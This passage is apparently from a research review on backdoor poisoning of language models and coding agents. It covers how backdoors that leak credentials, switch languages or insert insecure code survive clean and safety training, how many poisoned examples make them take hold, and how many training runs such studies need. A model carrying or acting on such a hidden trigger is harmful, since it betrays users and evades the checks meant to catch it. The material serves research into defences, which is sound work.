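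Longer training on clean data removed more of the backdoor in the Llama fine-tuning experiments. When all the poisoned examples came at the start, the attack success rate fell to nearly zero after 100,000 clean examples, regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, measured the effect on coding agents, models that edit files and run commands to fix software. A trigger in the text made the agent send a file of credentials to an attacker. The researchers put this backdoor into three Qwen models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, then fine-tuned each on successful examples of ordinary coding work for 3,000 updates. They then ran 150 steps of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good solutions.

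All three models had an ASR of 100% before the clean training. The table shows the ASR after it, with the trigger at a random position in the conversation (with Clopper-Pearson intervals for 100 test cases) and at the first possible position.

| Model size | Random position, after fine-tuning (%) | 95% interval (%) | Random position, after reinforcement learning (%) | First position, after fine-tuning (%) | First position, after reinforcement learning (%) |
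|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8 | 3.5 to 15.2 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 billion | 20 | 12.7 to 29.2 | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| 30 billion | 7 | 2.9 to 13.9 | 8 | 6 | 12 |

The attack success rate (ASR) fell by 80 to 93 percentage points in three models with confirmed backdoors, which is strong evidence that clean fine-tuning weakened this attack. The ASR left after fine-tuning is less certain. ASR went up and down during fine-tuning, so stopping at a different update would have given different figures. The intervals cover only variation from the choice of test cases. Each model also had only one training sequence, which is too few to tell whether models with 7 billion parameters tend to keep more of the backdoor or this particular model happened to.

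The position of the trigger also mattered. The 7-billion-parameter model had an ASR of 2% when the trigger was at the first position and 20% when it appeared elsewhere, so testing only the first position would have made the defence look almost completely effective.

The increase from 6% to 12% in the largest model is weak evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen a backdoor. Its statistical significance depends on which of the 100 cases succeeded each time. An exact paired test gives a p-value of 3% if all six original successes remained and six new ones appeared, but 7% if one original success disappeared and seven new ones appeared. The increase was also the largest of six changes, and three of the other five were zero. Zhan and colleagues say it is unresolved whether such increases are reproducible.

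Clean training lowered ASR in all of these experiments, which cover several models and three planted behaviours: switching to German, complying with harmful requests and leaking credentials. The reduction therefore survives repetition in the broad sense. In the fine-tuning studies, the remaining ASR ranged from almost zero to 20%, and no study has repeated one configuration often enough to predict it. None of the backdoors was specially designed to last.

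### Safety training

Unlike general clean training, safety training teaches a model how to respond to particular kinds of request. Souly and colleagues simulated it for their language-switching backdoor by fine-tuning poisoned models on German questions with English answers. The switch to German stood in for harmful behaviour, so these examples taught the models to avoid German even when a user seemed to ask for it.

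They applied this to two GPT-3.5-turbo models, one poisoned with 90 examples out of 10,000 and the other with 180 out of 10,000. About 100 of the new examples reduced ASR to below 30%, though not to zero. For Pythia-6.9B, 2,000 examples brought ASR close to 0%, with or without general instruction tuning first.

The result is encouraging, but it comes from only three starting models. Even if we count all three as successes, the 95% confidence interval for the share of such models on which the method works extends down to 29%. The test also favoured the defender, because the new examples directly contradicted the planted behaviour. A developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does can't write such examples, and ordinary safety data may contain nothing about leaking files or inserting flaws into code.

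*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known evidence that backdoors can survive safety training. The team fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to write insecure code or hostile messages when a trigger was present. According to Souly and colleagues' summary, the backdoors survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models and those trained to reason in hidden text before answering. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, was the most effective method tested at removing the backdoors, especially from smaller models.

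The two studies are therefore compatible. Souly and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning. GPT-3.5-turbo is a large model, but they suspect that OpenAI's service trains only a small set of added weights. A backdoor stored in so few weights may be easier to remove.

In one *Sleeper Agents* configuration, the model inserted slightly more insecure code after safety training by reinforcement learning than before it. According to Zhan and colleagues, the *Sleeper Agents* team considered random noise and improved general coding ability as explanations. Repeating the safety training from the same backdoored model with several seeds would show whether the increase was noise. If the increase persisted, the team could test the second explanation by training the model on ordinary coding tasks alone.

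Safety training can remove a simple backdoor when the training examples cover the planted behaviour, but it can't be relied on to remove an unknown one. One surviving backdoor disproves the claim that safety training always works, but showing that it usually works would require testing it on many independently poisoned models.

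## How many runs does a sound study need, and what should it report?

The number of runs a study needs depends on its claim. One run can show that an attack is possible. Showing that it usually works takes at least six runs, and comparing two similar settings can take dozens of runs per setting.

### Possible or reliable?

To show that an attack is possible, researchers need one model with a working backdoor and one clean control trained the same way without the poison. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter software agent to leak credentials once the date in its instructions reached a chosen year. The agent did so on 99.6% of 1,000 triggered prompts, and the control never did. Ruling out chance doesn't require a second run in this case, because nothing in a clean model's training would lead it to produce the exact upload command that leaks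 the credentials. Studies of subtler behaviours, such as favouring one brand, need several controls, because the frequency of these behaviours also varies between clean models.

Failed runs do not weaken a claim that an attack is possible. But if only one run in 20 worked, readers need to know about the other 19, or they may think the attack is reliable.

A claim of reliability is about the share of all possible runs that would succeed. If every run succeeds, the lower end of the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval passes 50% after 6 runs, 80% after 17 and 90% after 36. Any failure increases the number of runs needed.

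Four runs are too few to estimate precisely how often a backdoor attack succeeds. Pallakonda and colleagues trained 161 models with different amounts of poisoned and clean data, using four seeds for each combination near the point where the backdoor began to work. They counted a run as successful if its ASR was at least 90%. With 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples, the four ASRs were 99.7%, 99.6%, 88.6% and 23.1%. Two successes out of four give an interval of about 7% to 93% for the chance of success, so they declined to estimate that chance for any single combination. They could still report that, across all the runs, none with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded.

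### Is one setting worse than another?

If each run either succeeds or fails, Fisher's exact test can compare two settings. It gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one, assuming the setting makes no difference. With three runs per setting, even three successes against none gives a two-sided p-value of 0.10, so three runs per setting cannot reach the usual 5% cut-off. With four runs per setting, four successes against none gives 0.03.

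With four runs per setting, a difference is statistically significant only if all runs succeed in one setting and all fail in the other. If the true success rates are 90% and 10%, this happens 43% of the time. With five runs per setting, the result can include one exception and still be significant, so the test detects the difference 74% of the time. This chance of detecting a real difference is the study's power, and researchers usually aim for 80%. Telling a 90% success rate from a 50% one with that power takes about 25 runs per setting.

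When ASR varies gradually, comparing the average ASRs uses more of the information. The number of runs per setting is then approximately

*R* = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / Δ² ≈ 15.7 × (σ/Δ)²,

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% significance level and 80% power.

| Difference to detect (points) | Runs per setting, σ = 15 points | Runs per setting, σ = 30 points |
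|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4 | 16 |
| 20 | 9 | 36 |
| 15 | 16 | 63 |
| 10 | 36 | 142 |
| 5 | 142 | 566 |

A *t* test needs one or two more runs than the table gives, because researchers have to estimate σ from the same data. Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning, gives the same formula. With a standard deviation of 5 points between runs, confirming a 2-point gain takes about 99 seeds per setting. The σ in the formula must come from repeated training, since an error bar based on test prompts would give far too few runs.

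Researchers often estimate σ from a small pilot, and the estimate can be badly wrong. In *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer give an example in which a comparison needed 17 runs per setting, but an unlucky five-run pilot would have suggested 7. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs, more than most poisoning studies use for their main result. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of speech models, bases its recommended seed numbers on six runs and describes them as accurate only to an order of magnitude, which is about right for a pilot of that size. If six pilot runs have a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% interval for the true value is 9 to 37 points, so detecting a 15-point difference could take from 7 to 95 runs per setting.

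Comparisons of a few runs can also show differences that do not exist. Colas and colleagues compared two sets of five runs and got a p-value of 0.03, although both sets came from the same algorithm. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes a similar result after splitting ten runs of one configuration into two groups of five. A test at the 5% level should produce a false difference one time in 20, so two examples prove little. Colas and colleagues measured the rate by repeatedly splitting 42 runs of one algorithm at random. With five runs per group, bootstrap intervals showed a false difference about 10% of the time, and Welch's *t* test did so slightly more than 5% of the time. They therefore recommend Welch's test, which also allows the two settings to have different standard deviations.

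### Are two settings equivalent?

Equivalence usually takes more runs to establish than a difference of the same size. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, give a formula for the number of runs per setting. For a 5% error rate and 80% power, it comes to about

*R* = 17.1 × (σ/δ)²,

where δ is the equivalence margin. With a standard deviation of 15 points and a margin of 10, that is 39 runs per setting. This assumes that the two settings have exactly the same average. If the true difference is 5 points, the number rises to about 112.

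Knopov and Shvai applied this to an earlier comparison of two ways to train image models, with two runs of each. The average scores differed by less than 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is within the equivalence margin of 0.01, but the equivalence test was inconclusive. Given the variation in those runs, two runs per method had only about a 3% chance of confirming equivalence, and 80% power would have required 12 runs per method. The figure of 12 is itself very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 4 to 3,542, because it depends on a standard deviation estimated from so few runs.

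Knopov and Shvai advise using at least five runs even when their formula gives a smaller number, because they do not trust it below five. They also found that planning with the upper confidence limit of the pilot variance, instead of the estimate itself, makes a study much less likely to have too few runs.

### Mean, worst run or share of successes?

The four *SilentCall* runs with 2,000 poisoned examples look very different depending on the summary:

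| Question | Summary | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the trigger work, averaged over many victims? | Mean ASR | 77.8% |
| How likely is one victim's model to have a strong backdoor? | Share of runs with an ASR of at least 90% | 2 of 4 |
| How strong a backdoor might a defender face? | Highest ASR | 99.7% |
| How badly could the attack turn out for the attacker? | Lowest ASR | 23.1% |

The share of successful runs is the most useful figure for an attacker who gets only one run. A developer testing a defence may care more about the highest ASR, since one surviving backdoor could do serious harm. A study that reports only the mean would leave out both figures.

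The worst result depends heavily on the number of runs. If a defence fails in 10% of runs, three runs have a 27% chance of including a failure, while 29 runs have a 95% chance. A defence tested three times will therefore tend to look safer than an equally good one tested 30 times.

The share of successes depends on the cut-off. Lowering it from 90% to 85% would turn two successes out of four into three. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) recommends performance profiles, which show the share of runs above every possible cut-off. It also recommends the interquartile mean, which averages only the middle half of the results. This is more stable than an ordinary mean but suits security research poorly. Here it would drop the runs at 99.7% and 23.1% and give 94.1%, which would hide that one attack mostly failed.

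To compare two methods, *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) suggests estimating the probability that a run with one would beat a run with the other. It treats an improvement as meaningful if the confidence interval for that probability lies entirely above 50% and extends past 75%. In simulations with 50 runs per method, this rule missed about 30% of meaningful improvements, while comparing single runs missed about 75%. The probability is also easy to interpret. For example, 80% would mean that a defence lowers ASR in four out of five pairs of runs.

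### What should change between runs?

Bethard objects that changing only the seed samples a "small biased slice" of the models developers might train, because they also choose different learning rates, batch sizes and other settings. Bethard recommends varying all of these when comparing families of models, and accepts changing only the seed when nothing else can vary.

The broader its claim, the more a poisoning study needs to vary between runs. Changing the seed is enough for a claim about one configuration, if the seed controls everything normally left to chance. A claim that 50 examples can poison a certain model is broader, because the attacker does not know how the victim will train it. Running more seeds at one learning rate would not have shown how much the learning rate mattered in the GPT-3.5-turbo experiments. To support the broader claim, researchers could randomly draw the learning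 rate and batch size for each run from realistic ranges. The results would vary more, so the study would need more runs.

Bouthillier and colleagues measured several sources of random variation on five machine-learning tasks, none of which involved poisoning. They changed one source at a time, with 200 seeds for each. Redrawing the data caused the most variance. Changing the initial weights usually caused less than half as much, about the same as changing the data order.

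They also showed why repeating runs can stop helping. If ρ is the correlation between runs that share some random choice, such as the same poisoned examples, the variance of the mean over *R* runs is

Var(mean ASR) = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*R*).

More runs shrink only the second term. With a standard deviation of 15 points and a ρ of 0.5, ten runs give a standard error of 11.1 points, and even an unlimited number of runs would leave it at 10.6. If everything varied independently, ten runs would give a standard error of 4.7 points.

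In the experiments, 100 runs that differed only in their initial weights were at most as informative as two fully independent repeats. Varying everything except the search for good training settings was as informative as 2 to 100 independent repeats, depending on the task, and took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 for repeating the search every time. Part of the benefit came from redrawing the test data, so a poisoning study that always uses the same prompts would gain less.

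For a main result, each run should therefore have newly drawn poisoned examples, a new initialisation and a new data order. *SilentCall* took the poisoned examples for each count from the start of one shuffled list, so all four seeds at a given count used the same examples. This makes different counts easier to compare, but the spread between seeds doesn't include variation from the choice of examples. Lelle's seed changed the examples, the initialisation and the data order, which is better for estimating the average.

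### Spending a limited budget

Repeating a full pretraining run often takes too much compute, but fine-tuning can take much less. The 161 *SilentCall* runs took at most about 270 hours on one A100 graphics processor, or less than two hours each. At that rate, 16 runs of each of two settings would take no more than 54 hours. Pallakonda and colleagues also found that training loss can't replace testing the finished models, since the four runs with ASRs between 23.1% and 99.7% had final losses within 0.007 of one another.

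Repeated runs take less compute on smaller models, but the results may not carry over to larger ones. Lelle's detector, which looks for signs of a backdoor in an adapter's weights, separated poisoned from clean adapters perfectly on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. On the 7-billion-parameter version its score fell to 0.65, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The score fell because the random initialisation affected the weights more than the poison did. Small models are useful for learning how much runs vary and which settings matter, but the main result needs a few runs at full size.

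Starting from a shared checkpoint saves even more compute. Souly and colleagues resumed Pythia's pretraining from the halfway point and trained for 100 or 300 steps, instead of repeating all 143,000. But runs that start this way share the same initial weights and early training, so the spread between them doesn't include random variation from those stages.

Researchers can also concentrate their runs where results vary most. They can use a coarse search with one seed to find the range of poison counts in which the backdoor takes hold, then do most of the repeats in that range. Results outside the range will be less precise, and an unlucky first search may point to the wrong range. *Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining* (2026) describes a similar plan for small language models. After a broad search, the researchers ran five seeds for each of six chosen settings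 at three training budgets, a total of 90 runs. This kind of plan may exclude settings that did badly in the first search only by chance.

In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun and colleagues trained 108 poisoned models in each of two model families with one seed, then repeated 18 in each family with a second seed. Two runs give almost no information about the spread of one configuration. But if the spread is similar across configurations, the 18 pairs in each family give an estimate of the typical standard deviation with an uncertainty of about −24% to +48%, which is much better than a six-run pilot. That assumption is weak because poisoning results vary far more at some poison counts than at others.

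Clean controls usually need fewer runs than poisoned models because they vary less. Suppose the standard deviation is 15 points for poisoned models and 2 points for clean ones. With 20 runs, an even split gives a standard error of 4.8 points for the difference between the two means, while 17 poisoned and 3 clean runs give 3.8.

A team may also start with a few runs and add more only if the result is unclear, but it has to fix the rule in advance. If there is no real difference, a team that tests for significance after each of five equal batches and stops at the first p-value below 5% will still find one about 14% of the time. *ERRAND* (2026), a study of memory in AI agents, planned eight runs for one important comparison and specified beforehand when it could extend to eleven. With two planned tests, a cut-off of about 3% for each keeps the overall false-positive rate near 5%. The stricter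 cut-off slightly raises the number of runs needed to detect a real difference.

### What to report

The ASR of every run is the most useful thing a paper can publish, because readers can then calculate whichever summary they need. The table lists the other information they need, with an invented example.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | With 40 poisoned examples in a training set of 2,000, most runs learn the backdoor |
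| Criteria set beforehand | A run succeeds if its ASR is at least 60%; the claim holds if the 95% interval for the share of successful runs is above 50%; ten runs, with no extension |
| What the seed changed | Poisoned examples, initial adapter weights and data order, all together |
| What stayed fixed | Base model, pool of clean examples, learning rate and test prompts |
| Test | 200 triggered prompts per run, one greedy answer to each, text-matching grader |
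| ASR of every run | 98%, 97%, 95%, 93%, 90%, 88%, 84%, 77%, 66%, 12% |
| Share of successful runs | 9 of 10; 95% Clopper-Pearson interval of 55% to nearly 100% |
| Mean ASR | 80%; 95% *t* interval of 62% to 98%, based on the ten runs |
| Clean controls | Three models with 40 clean examples in place of the poison; ASRs of 0.5%, 0.5% and 1.0% |
| Clean accuracy | 94% to 96% for poisoned models, 95% to 96% for controls |
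| Failed runs | One run crashed and the team restarted it with the same seed; no finished run left out |
| Pilot runs | Three, used to choose the poison count and not included in the results |

The run with an ASR of 12% has to stay in the results because training finished normally and only the attack failed. Leaving it out would raise the mean from 80% to 88% and cut the margin of error from 18 points to 8.
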